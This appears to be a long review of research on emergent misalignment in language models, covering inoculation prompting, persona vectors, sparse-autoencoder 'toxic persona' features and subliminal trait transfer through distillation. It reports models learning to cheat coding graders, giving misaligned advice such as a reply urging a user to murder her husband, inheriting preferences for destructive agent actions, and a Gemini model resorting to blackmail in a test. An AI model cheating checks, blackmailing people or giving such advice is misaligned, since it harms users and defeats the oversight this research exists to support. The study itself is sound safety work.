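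The triggers are hard to predict. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* used an invented word in place of an ordinary description, and prompts containing that word raised misalignment, often even when they negated the word. Surprise alone doesn't easily explain this, because a prompt that forbids a trait shouldn't make the trait more likely unless the model has linked it to the words rather than their meaning.

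The link between the training prompt and misaligned answers seems to be weaker when the model wrote the training answers itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt asking for obviously wrong answers. With that prompt restored, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had written the falsehoods itself, compared with 21.6 per cent if another model had. Including the reasoning behind each false answer also lowered the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1, from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent.

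### Distance from the default persona

These experiments used prompts chosen to match the trait. Developers also fine-tune models under prompts unrelated to the trait, such as "You are a helpful assistant". In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues try to predict how far a habit learned under one system prompt will spread to others. They propose that the persona a model shows without special instructions, its default persona, also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training that changes the default persona should therefore affect behaviour under all prompts, while training under a prompt that evokes a very different persona should mainly affect behaviour under that prompt.

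They trained two small models on four habits, which were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong answers and cheating on coding tests. Each habit was combined with 15 system prompts, which made 120 trained models. Some prompts described a role, such as an amnesiac or an angel, and one was a random string. For a model trained under the prompt $s$, the narrowness of a habit is

$$\Delta(s) = B(s) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(s_i)$$

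where $B(s)$ is how often the habit appears under the training prompt and $B(s_1), \dots, B(s_n)$ are its rates under the other prompts. A habit that appears 60 per cent of the time under its own prompt and 10 per cent elsewhere has a narrowness of 50 points. For brief reasoning, the researchers used the relative reduction in length instead.

To measure how far a system prompt is from the default, Zhao and colleagues put it before 10,000 web texts and averaged the model's internal state at the last token. They did the same without a system prompt and calculated the cosine distance between the two averages, all before any fine-tuning. The distance had an average correlation with narrowness of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. It therefore predicts fairly well which prompts will confine a habit better than others, though they caution that it doesn't predict how far a particular habit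 will spread.

The familiar prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did very little to confine cheating to the context in which it was learned. After Qwen3-4B learned to cheat under this prompt, it cheated on 69 per cent of coding tasks with the prompt and on 70 per cent with other prompts.

### Two rounds of training

Zhao and colleagues tried to change the distance from the default persona, because a correlation can't show that closeness to it causes habits to spread. They trained a model on one habit without a system prompt, then on the same or a different habit under some other prompt. In every combination, the first round made the habit from the second round spread more widely. When both rounds taught the goblin habit, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

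Much of that fall is unsurprising, because after the first round alone the model already mentioned goblins in 46 per cent of answers under other prompts. The second round alone produced a rate of 0.4 per cent, and both rounds together produced 68 per cent, so the increase from 46 to 68 still needs explaining. For cheating, the corresponding increase was only from 64.5 to 71 per cent.

Combinations of different habits avoid this problem. Training on goblins first reduced the narrowness of agreeing with wrong answers from 20.7 to 7.4 points and moved the later training prompts closer to the default persona. This is better evidence that the first round changed how the model learns under other prompts, although the size of the effect varied between combinations.

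In a more direct test, the researchers taught a model to respond to web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt exactly as it would without the prompt. They then trained the model to have a habit under that same prompt.

| First round | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: agreement | Narrowness: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful mentor made to match the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
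| Playful mentor made to match an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Unrelated "echo" prompt made to match an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

The first two rows support the model unevenly. The distance almost vanished, and agreement and cheating spread much more widely, but goblins remained mostly confined. In the last row, agreement became 9 points less narrow even though the distance barely changed. A simpler description of the intervention is that it teaches the language model to ignore the playful-mentor prompt, so the prompt can do little to confine these behaviors.

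### Tokens that every conversation shares

A system prompt can vary, but the software always inserts the same few tokens before each of an assistant's replies to mark whose turn it is. *The piggyback hypothesis of generalization*, a paper that the same group published in June 2026, proposes that these tokens carry trained behaviour to unrelated questions. The same tokens come just before the answer to a request for code and the answer to a question about marriage, so if training changes what the model does at those tokens, the change will be present whatever the user asks.

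Patching can test this. A researcher runs the trained model but replaces its internal state at chosen tokens in one layer with the untrained model's state on the same input. If the trained behaviour becomes rarer, that part of the state was contributing to it. Zhao and colleagues used this method from the piggyback paper in their work on personas. In a Qwen model that had learned to cheat under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the tokens that open the assistant's turn lowered cheating from 72 to 46 per cent.

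They then compared models whose habits had spread to different degrees. The more widely a habit had spread, the more it depended on the tokens that open the reply and the less it depended on the tokens of the system prompt. Zhao and colleagues infer that the shared tokens may carry the default persona, which would make the piggyback hypothesis part of the mechanism behind their model.

That conclusion isn't certain, because the opening tokens are also the last ones before the answer. By then the model has gathered information from the earlier conversation, so patching there removes more than what training attached to the tokens themselves. The comparison between broad and narrow habits is stronger evidence than the fall in cheating, because the opening tokens are in the same position in every model.

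### Where the accounts disagree

All three accounts can explain why, in Vetter and colleagues' experiment, harmful documents had a less reliable effect than questions and answers with the same content. Raw documents don't contain the tokens that open an assistant's reply and are unlikely to evoke the assistant's default persona. Harmful text is also less surprising in a document than in an assistant's reply. The accounts can explain the effect of how first-person reactions were framed in Wu and colleagues' experiment just as well, so neither result helps to choose between them.

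The two explanations make different predictions about prompts that are unusual but irrelevant. If surprise matters, telling a model that it is an amnesiac shouldn't stop it from learning to mention goblins everywhere, because amnesia doesn't make goblins more likely. If distance matters, the prompt should help prevent this. The correlations across 15 prompts support the distance explanation, since most of those prompts described none of the four habits.

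The review experiment supports surprise, rather than distance from the default persona, as the explanation. The sentences about ambiance and shoe size have the same form, and neither gives the model a new character, so they are presumably about equally far from the default persona. Only the sentence about ambiance worked well. The code prompts with and without the subtle error also support surprise. Nobody measured how far these prompts are from the default persona, which would be an easy check. The "malicious, evil assistant" prompt can't separate the two explanations, because it both describes the bad conduct and evokes an unusual character.

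The simplest form of the piggyback hypothesis predicts that a habit will spread to any system prompt, because the tokens that open the reply are always the same. But when a model learned to mention goblins under some system prompts, goblins appeared in only 0.4 per cent of its answers under others. So the shared tokens can't be enough to spread a habit. They may spread it only when the earlier context doesn't let the model distinguish the training situation from others.

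### What happens to the trait one wants to keep

Inoculation prompting is selective because the developer describes what the model shouldn't learn. Coding models trained entirely on cheating solutions could still improve. With two of four inoculation prompts, a Qwen base model solved more problems correctly after training than before. But in the maths experiment, most prompts that reduced agreement also slightly reduced accuracy on the trained task. A prompt asking for Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn to write in capitals less strongly, though it didn't have this effect in Qwen.

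A fixed prompt can also make the wanted trait depend on that prompt, so the trait weakens when the prompt is removed. Varying the prompt's wording restores some of the wanted trait, but also some of the unwanted one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes a "stratified" version of the method to preserve wanted traits. All versions require the developer to know in advance which trait to describe.

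Zhao and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require this. Their persona-preserving regularization adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f_0(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\right)\right]$$

Here $f_0$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ the model in training, $x$ a user's message and $s_\emptyset$ the default context without a system prompt. The model learns the task under a training prompt, and the penalty keeps its answers without that prompt close to the original model's. In Qwen3-4B, the penalty reduced the rate of goblins under other prompts from 39 to 4.5 per cent and slightly increased it under the training prompt. The penalty applies to good habits as well as bad ones, so a company that wanted clearer explanations everywhere would probably find them confined to the training prompt.

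The results were different in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues used a slightly different form of the penalty and trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could trick. The table gives averages over four test prompts.

| Training | Correct solutions | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44% | 50% |
| Standard penalty for changing the model | 40% | 0% |
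| Inoculation prompting | 39% | 38% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44% | under 1% |

The persona-preserving penalty kept the full accuracy gain and prevented cheating even under the training prompt. The researchers suggest that a model that rarely tries to cheat is rarely rewarded for it, whereas fine-tuning on examples teaches cheating directly. Inoculation prompting did poorly, perhaps because the training prompt explained the loophole and left the model little reason to practise real solutions. Dubiński and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in its own reinforcement learning. The two results don't conflict, because Anthropic's figure measures the spread to other kinds of misconduct, not the cheating itself.

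Confining a harmful trait to certain contexts can also make it harder to find. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice, with a made-up session number in every system prompt. After ordinary training, the model gave misaligned answers 57 per cent of the time with the number and 49 per cent without it. After training with the penalty, the rates were 69 and 3 per cent.

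## What changes inside the model

A model can produce the same hostile sentence because it has learned stock phrases, a general tone or a persona, so researchers also study its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. One early discovery from studying activations came from a model trained on reviews.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. After each character, the network updated 4,096 numbers, called units, that summarised the text so far. They then trained a simple classifier to sort reviews into positive and negative using these units. The classifier relied on very few units, and one of them carried almost all the information about sentiment.

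Surprisingly, a classifier using that unit alone labelled 92.3 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 per cent using all 4,096 units. The unit also affected what the network wrote. Fixing it at +1 produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", while fixing it at −1 produced mostly complaints, although one sample began "Great little item".

Radford and colleagues suggest that the unit developed because sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review. If the first three sentences are furious, the fourth probably will be too. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the network did worse on text unlike reviews.

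Those reviews varied in sentiment, so the network had to track it. In a corpus of one-star reviews, sentiment hardly varies, and a model can lower its loss just by always predicting negative text.

### From a unit to a direction

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a long vector of numbers for each token and add to it at every layer. Researchers can find a direction for sentiment in this vector much as Wu and colleagues found their belief directions, by subtracting one average internal state $h$ from another:

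$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

$P$ is the set of positive texts and $N$ the set of negative ones. Suppose a state had two numbers instead of thousands. Two positive reviews give (3, 5) and (5, 1), which average (4, 3). Two negative reviews give (1, 4) and (−1, 2), which average (0, 3). Subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives the direction, (4, 0). The second number varies from review to review, perhaps with the subject, but its average is the same in both sets, so it cancels.

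So far this is only a correlation, and the model might not use the direction when it writes. To test for a causal effect, the researcher adds a multiple of $d$ to the state as the model writes. If a neutral sentence about trams has the state (2, 6), adding −0.5 times $d$ changes it to (0, 6), and the first number is now typical of a negative review. If the model goes on to condemn the trams, and adding a random vector of the same length has no such effect, the direction influences what the model writes.

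Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, calculated a direction for sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of small models. They derived it from simple statements about films using five methods, including subtracting averages, and all five gave similar results. As they added more of the negative direction to the opening of an enthusiastic review, the continuations became steadily more negative.

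Removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. If guessing gives 50 per cent, for example, a model that had scored 90 per cent would fall to about 60. Nearly half of the loss came from removing the direction only at commas, where the model seems to store the sentiment of the preceding words.

Other tests gave weaker results. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of positive and negative phrases and, at one layer, swapped only the part of the model's internal state that lay along one direction. Using the direction found by subtracting averages reversed a Pythia model's classification in 17 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for a direction optimised for this purpose and under 1 per cent for a random one. The sentiment direction clearly has an effect, but the model also has other information about sentiment.

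### Tone and valence can move separately

Positive and negative reviews also differ in wording and subject, so a direction calculated from them may combine these properties with sentiment. To separate them, Du, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 221 invented events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences (*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, 2026). In one event, a restaurant changes a reservation time and tells its customers either clearly or badly.

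The researchers subtracted the model's internal state for each bad outcome from its state for the matching good outcome. Averaged over many events, these differences pointed in nearly the same direction whether the texts varied in tone or in audience. But in a typical pair, this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference. Part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience, and much of it probably reflects each pair's wording.

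Du and colleagues then removed the shared sentiment direction and used what was left to steer the tone of a Llama model. In blind comparisons, judges found the steered text closer to the intended tone 92.8 per cent of the time, and 98.7 per cent of the outputs kept the requested sentiment. A model can therefore become more formal or more casual without becoming more negative. Training on one-star reviews could change both tone and sentiment, and a test that measures only sentiment would miss the change in tone.

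### Persona vectors

In work published by Anthropic in 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied the same kind of subtraction to character traits and called the results persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A model answers the same questions under two prompts, one that brings out a trait such as "evil" and one that suppresses it. A model judge discards answers that are incoherent or don't fit their prompt. For each prompt, the researcher averages the model's internal states over the remaining answers, then subtracts one average from the other to get the vector $v$.

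To compare the vectors' effects fairly, Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale them to the model:

$$h' = h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical length of the model's internal states at that layer. With $c = 0.1$, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical state.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used persona vectors to monitor fine-tuning and to filter training data. A natural method is to measure the projection of a state on the vector, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, which is how far the state lies in that direction. In the two-number example, the projection of the tram sentence on the sentiment direction falls from 2 to 0. If the replies in a dataset have a larger projection on the "evil" vector than the model's own replies to the same questions, training on them would probably make the model more evil.

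The size of the change is harder to predict from the data alone. *From Data to Behavior* (2026), which uses a different method, predicted that training would make a Qwen model show one hidden behaviour 23 per cent of the time, but the actual rate was 63 per cent. Searching the same data for suspicious keywords or meanings predicted nothing.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors in OLMo-3 7B after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Vectors from early copies of the model still steered the finished assistant, although the directions kept changing for some time. This fits the persona selection model, in which a model learns many characters during pretraining and later training selects one.

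During pretraining, the "evil" vector reached nearly its full effect early, while the "humorous" vector still had hardly any effect by the end. Training on example conversations then weakened the effect of only the "impolite" vector. The "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors weakened later, when the developers trained the model on ranked responses. An assistant's politeness may therefore come largely from the polite examples in its training. If so, fine-tuning on rude reviews could undo some of that politeness without making the model evil.

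Some traits are not represented well by a single vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is more reliable when the differences between the two texts in each pair point in the same direction across pairs. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel out, and their average represents none of them well.

### OpenAI's persona features

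To find a persona vector, researchers must choose a trait in advance. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for traits that nobody had specified. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states by adding together a few directions from a large collection. The collection for GPT-4o contained 2.1 million directions, known as features or latents. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly.

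The OpenAI team measured these features on 44 prompts, before and after training GPT-4o on bad advice. They selected the 1,000 features that had increased most and added each one to the original model. Ten stood out because they made the model's answers misaligned but still coherent. Subtracting these features from misaligned models reduced the misalignment. The strongest feature, which the team named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

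Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters the model learned about in pretraining, including malicious and sarcastic ones. In their account, training on the harmful dataset strengthens such a character because this makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss. The stronger character also changes the model's answers about other subjects, such as marriage and power.

Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, and one responds to scathing reviews of entertainment and other experiences. Words associated with it include "dreadful", "lousy" and "crappy". Training on one-star reviews seems likely to strengthen this feature, and adding enough of it to GPT-4o produces misaligned answers. But one-star reviews may not cause misalignment, since the team may have added far more of the feature than training on reviews would. A good test would be to train a model on the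 reviews and then measure both the scathing-review and toxic-persona features.

The features also varied with the training data. Obviously wrong advice strengthened features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. This may help explain why different harmful datasets led to different kinds of misconduct in the study by Domingues and colleagues.

Features can reveal a change before ordinary tests do. The toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data were bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers. With health-advice data, misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the data were bad.

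Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis in four open models. Adding one feature to Google's Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful training. Randomly selected features that had also changed during training produced almost none, so steering in itself doesn't cause misalignment.

However, the features that changed most in training were not the ones that caused the most misalignment when added. The researchers also chose candidate features for their apparent meaning, such as manipulation or mockery, and only a fifth of these produced misalignment. A large rise in a feature with a sinister label is therefore weak evidence that the feature causes misalignment.

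### Blocking a persona during training

Even if adding a direction causes misalignment, fine-tuning might cause it in some other way. Nadaf (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* by removing a set of directions throughout training. The directions came from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read identical replies after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, so the difference in its internal state had to come from the description.

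Nadaf did this for four subjects, including code and sports, and found that the resulting directions overlapped far more than random ones would. About 82 per cent of what they shared lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style, so the overlap was mostly not due to tone.

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful training only | 27.7% |
| Harmful training with persona directions removed | 0.0% |
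| Harmful training with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| No harmful training, persona directions added | Up to 45.4% |

The apparently cured model in the second row also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, and its score for giving such advice fell from 0.90 to zero. The model may need the persona to give reckless advice on even one subject, or the intervention may have removed its ability to represent any bad character. The bad-advice score also came from the same judge's alignment ratings, so anything that improved those ratings would lower it.

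When Nadaf removed the directions from an already misaligned model, misalignment fell by only 36 per cent. The directions seem necessary for misalignment to develop, but much of it can continue without them afterwards. All of these results come from one model.

### Why training finds the general solution

A model trained on bad medical advice usually becomes misaligned more generally, even though it could lower its loss by giving bad advice only about medicine. To find out why, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained a narrowly misaligned model and compared it with a generally misaligned one in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*.

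The researchers kept the misalignment narrow by penalizing changes to the model's answers on other subjects, a method similar to Zhao and colleagues' persona-preserving penalty. Mixing in good advice on other subjects had not worked. The model can therefore learn a narrow solution, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

The researchers first compared the efficiency of the two solutions, meaning how far each lowered the training loss for a given size of change to the model's parameters. The general solution was more efficient. To illustrate with invented numbers, a general change of a certain size might reduce the loss from 2.0 to 1.5, while a narrow change of the same size might reduce it only to 1.7. Training starts from no change and takes small steps that reduce the loss, so it would tend to move towards the general solution.

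They then changed each solution slightly and measured how much the training loss rose. It rose less for the general solution, so that solution was more stable. This probably matters in practice because each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, which makes it hard to maintain a solution that works only with precise weights.

The general solution also had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text. One possible reason is that fiction and web pages contain many thoroughly bad characters but few who are harmful only when discussing medicine. Soligo and colleagues did not run pretraining experiments to test such ideas. In a talk on the work, they acknowledged that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they hadn't tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise.

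Models trained on different harmful datasets seem to learn much the same general solution. Their misalignment vectors had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Removing one model's vector from models trained on other data realigned them too.

Another way to limit the spread is to train only part of the network. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three neighbouring layers at a time on unsafe medical advice, then compared how often the model gave unsafe answers about medicine and about do-it-yourself jobs. On a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, each increase in unsafe medical answers came with an increase in unsafe do-it-yourself answers that was 0.63 times as large when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 times as large when they trained the last three. This pattern doesn't hold for every trait, since sycophancy spread about equally whether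 they trained the first or last layers. Steering worked best in the middle layers, so the best layers for adding a direction aren't necessarily those where training spreads a trait most.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the whole phenomenon. It found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment and suggests that superficial properties of the data may explain part of the behaviour. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but largely because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. This is a good reason to match the length of training answers, but length can't explain Nadaf's directions, which came from identical replies before any harmful training.

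### Superposition

Minegishi and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Vetter and colleagues, offer a geometric explanation for the spread. A model represents more features than its internal state has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions therefore can't all be at right angles, so strengthening one feature also partly strengthens others that point in similar directions. According to Minegishi and colleagues, fine-tuning data are more likely to cause emergent misalignment if the data's features lie close to toxic ones.

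For example, suppose bad car advice has the direction (1, 0) and cruelty has the direction (0.8, 0.6). Training that adds 2 units of bad car advice changes the state by (2, 0). The projection of this change on the cruelty direction is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the model also becomes crueller, although no training example was cruel. A feature with the direction (0, 1) wouldn't change.

This explanation doesn't require the model to infer what kind of person gives bad car advice. A trait could in principle spread to a neighbouring feature with an unrelated meaning, but features with related meanings often have similar directions, so the geometric and persona explanations will often predict the same thing. Wang and colleagues found that their misaligned-persona features were closer to one another than random features were. Testing which explanation is right would require a harmless feature that lies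 close to a toxic one, or a feature that suggests a bad character but lies far from the toxic ones.

Other evidence also suggests that the model's state before training matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on different questions before harmful training predicted how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. This fits the geometric explanation, but we would also expect it if the model already associated some questions with bad characters.

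### Traces of the training data

Training on a narrow dataset changes a model's internal states even when the model reads unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly trained models, including some trained on false facts about cake baking and some on risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between the two versions' internal states at each of the first five tokens.

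The researchers translated these differences into words and also added them to the fine-tuned model's state while it wrote. With its difference added, the financial model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with advice on high-growth stocks. The cake model produced something like a baking manual.

GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained for, without seeing the training data. With the activation results and up to five questions to the models, it identified the general purpose in 91 per cent of cases. With 50 questions but no activation results, it managed 39 per cent. It largely identified specific details, such as the particular false facts, in 30 per cent of cases with the activation results and 1 per cent without them.

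Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the state along the trace with the original model's values. Predictions of the training texts got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two.

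This also suggests how training on one-star reviews could affect a model's answer about trams. The reviews share a subject, a tone and a verdict, and the model could reproduce all three in unrelated conversations. Such a constant bias would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that their adapters made certain replies more likely whatever the situation. It would also be a simpler change than adopting a reviewer's outlook, because the model wouldn't need to infer what a reviewer would think of trams.

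Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces. Even one ordinary text for every ten training texts made a substantial difference, and when there were equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify what the training was for. The models also tended to learn the false facts less well with ordinary text mixed in, most clearly in a small Llama model.

Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models may not represent models with ordinary training well. They found few or no traces in models that had been through broad chat training, while models adapted to a somewhat wider field fell between these and the narrowly trained ones. A method that easily detects a trait in a model trained only on bad advice may fail on a commercial assistant, whose training data cover many subjects and tones. The researchers recommend mixing as much unrelated data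 into the training data for such experiments as possible without losing the behaviour under study.

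## Traits passed on through model-written data and seen in released assistants

Commercial developers often use distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the answers of an existing one (the teacher). They usually filter the answers first so that the student learns the teacher's skills without its faults. The student often picks up the faults anyway, sometimes from answers in which no reader could find them.

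### A preference for owls

Alex Cloud and colleagues described an extreme case, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They told GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384" (Brodsky, *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*). They discarded any output that broke a strict format or referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the rest and asked it about its preferences.

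The student model named its teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a control student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems.

Misalignment spread in the same way. Betley and colleagues trained models on numbers from an "evil" GPT-4o, and the data included 666 and 911. Cloud and colleagues removed such numbers, but students of a misaligned teacher still gave more misaligned answers, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. One student's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband became the title of Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

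Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters missed some references to the traits. Cloud replied in Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from. This makes an overlooked reference unlikely, but the numbers could still contain a pattern that a model learns in training but a reader wouldn't notice.

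### Why copying numbers can change a favourite animal

In a made-up example, a network has only two weights, both starting at zero. The numbers it outputs depend on the sum of the weights, and its preference for owls depends only on the second weight. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises the second weight to 1, which raises the sum to 1 and changes the numbers. The student also starts with both weights at zero and is trained only to match the teacher's numbers. Both weights affect the sum equally, so training raises them equally until each is 0.5. The student's preference for owls is now half as strong as the teacher's, though its training data contained no mention of owls. If the numbers depended only on the first weight, the same training would not change the student's preference for owls.

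Real networks have billions of weights, but the reasoning still holds for one small step. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix $J$ record how much each output changes with each weight. If the student starts from the same weights and reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is approximately

$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta$$

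where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the training data are about. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that when it is positive, a small enough step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's. For a similar case, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that the two models have the same $J$ because they start from the same weights. With different starting weights, there is no such guarantee.

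The argument covers only one training step, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied training over many steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher and student started from the same weights. The teacher learned to read digits, while the student learned only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55 per cent of real digits on average, compared with 10 per cent from guessing.

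On 78 per cent of steps, copying the spare outputs also pushed the student towards reading digits better. The push was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 between the copying and digit-reading directions. But when Kitkana and Arora removed it from every step, digit accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. A very slight bias can therefore add up to a skill over training, at least in a network this small.

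Much of what a teacher model passes to its student seems to be a single activation direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal state mainly along one direction, and that a student trained on numbers the teacher wrote shifts in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. A Qwen student never acquired a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Adding the directions for these animals to the student before training didn't change its preferences either, so the model probably represents a liking for them only weakly.

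### Must teacher and student be the same model?

Cloud told Brodsky that subliminal learning occurs only when the teacher and student come from the same base model. For example, training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small base models that differ in known ways. They trained many students with different settings and counted those that became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal.

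| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

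Some transfer occurs even between different model families, so shared starting weights aren't necessary, though they make a very large difference. The table's medians exclude every student that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect between different models.

Tang and colleagues also investigated how the numbers carry the preference. They replaced each of the teacher's numbers with one drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number to begin a sequence. The shuffled data retained 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Part of the hidden signal is therefore which numbers the teacher favours, a pattern that anyone could count but nobody would connect with elephants.

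Ordinary text may carry a trait further than numbers do. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes work in which a teacher passed on a sentiment to other families of models through a standard set of instructions and answers, even after researchers paraphrased the whole dataset. That teacher got its sentiment from a prompt, but a model fine-tuned on one-star reviews might also pass on its negativity if somebody used it to write answers about gardening. Transfer is uneven, however. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a teacher's summaries of texts nearly always passed on a preference for whales but never passed on one for giraffes.

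A model judge is little help as a filter when the data contain nothing it can recognise. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the trait was a preference for destructive actions, and keyword filters had already removed the obvious cases. A judge then found only one more example to remove among 1,200. After its removal, the students' average rate of destructive actions went from 35.5 to 41.8 per cent. This rise means little because such runs vary so much by chance. One student's rate went from 8.8 to 27.8 per cent after the removal of that single example.

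### Traits that Gemini inherits

In June 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that filtering had often failed with Gemini too. Their earlier post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions whose training had stopped after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of training on example answers. Each released model scored about the same as its earlier version on tests of refusals, cheating and ethical dilemmas. Pretraining and SFT therefore seem to produce most of this behaviour, with reinforcement learning adding little. The researchers limit this conclusion to Gemini.

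Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* looks for the source of three traits in Gemini. The model expresses negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, sometimes doubts that the year is 2026 when asked to summarise a document from that year, and resorts to blackmail in a contrived test.

The team took 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, a model that lacks these traits, and trained copies of the Gemini 3 Flash base model on them. Each copy got the same prompts but answers from a different source: Gemini 3.1 Pro, the original OLMo data (written by other models), or one of two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Date confusion and blackmail persisted only with Gemini's answers, so these traits came largely from the model that wrote the answers.

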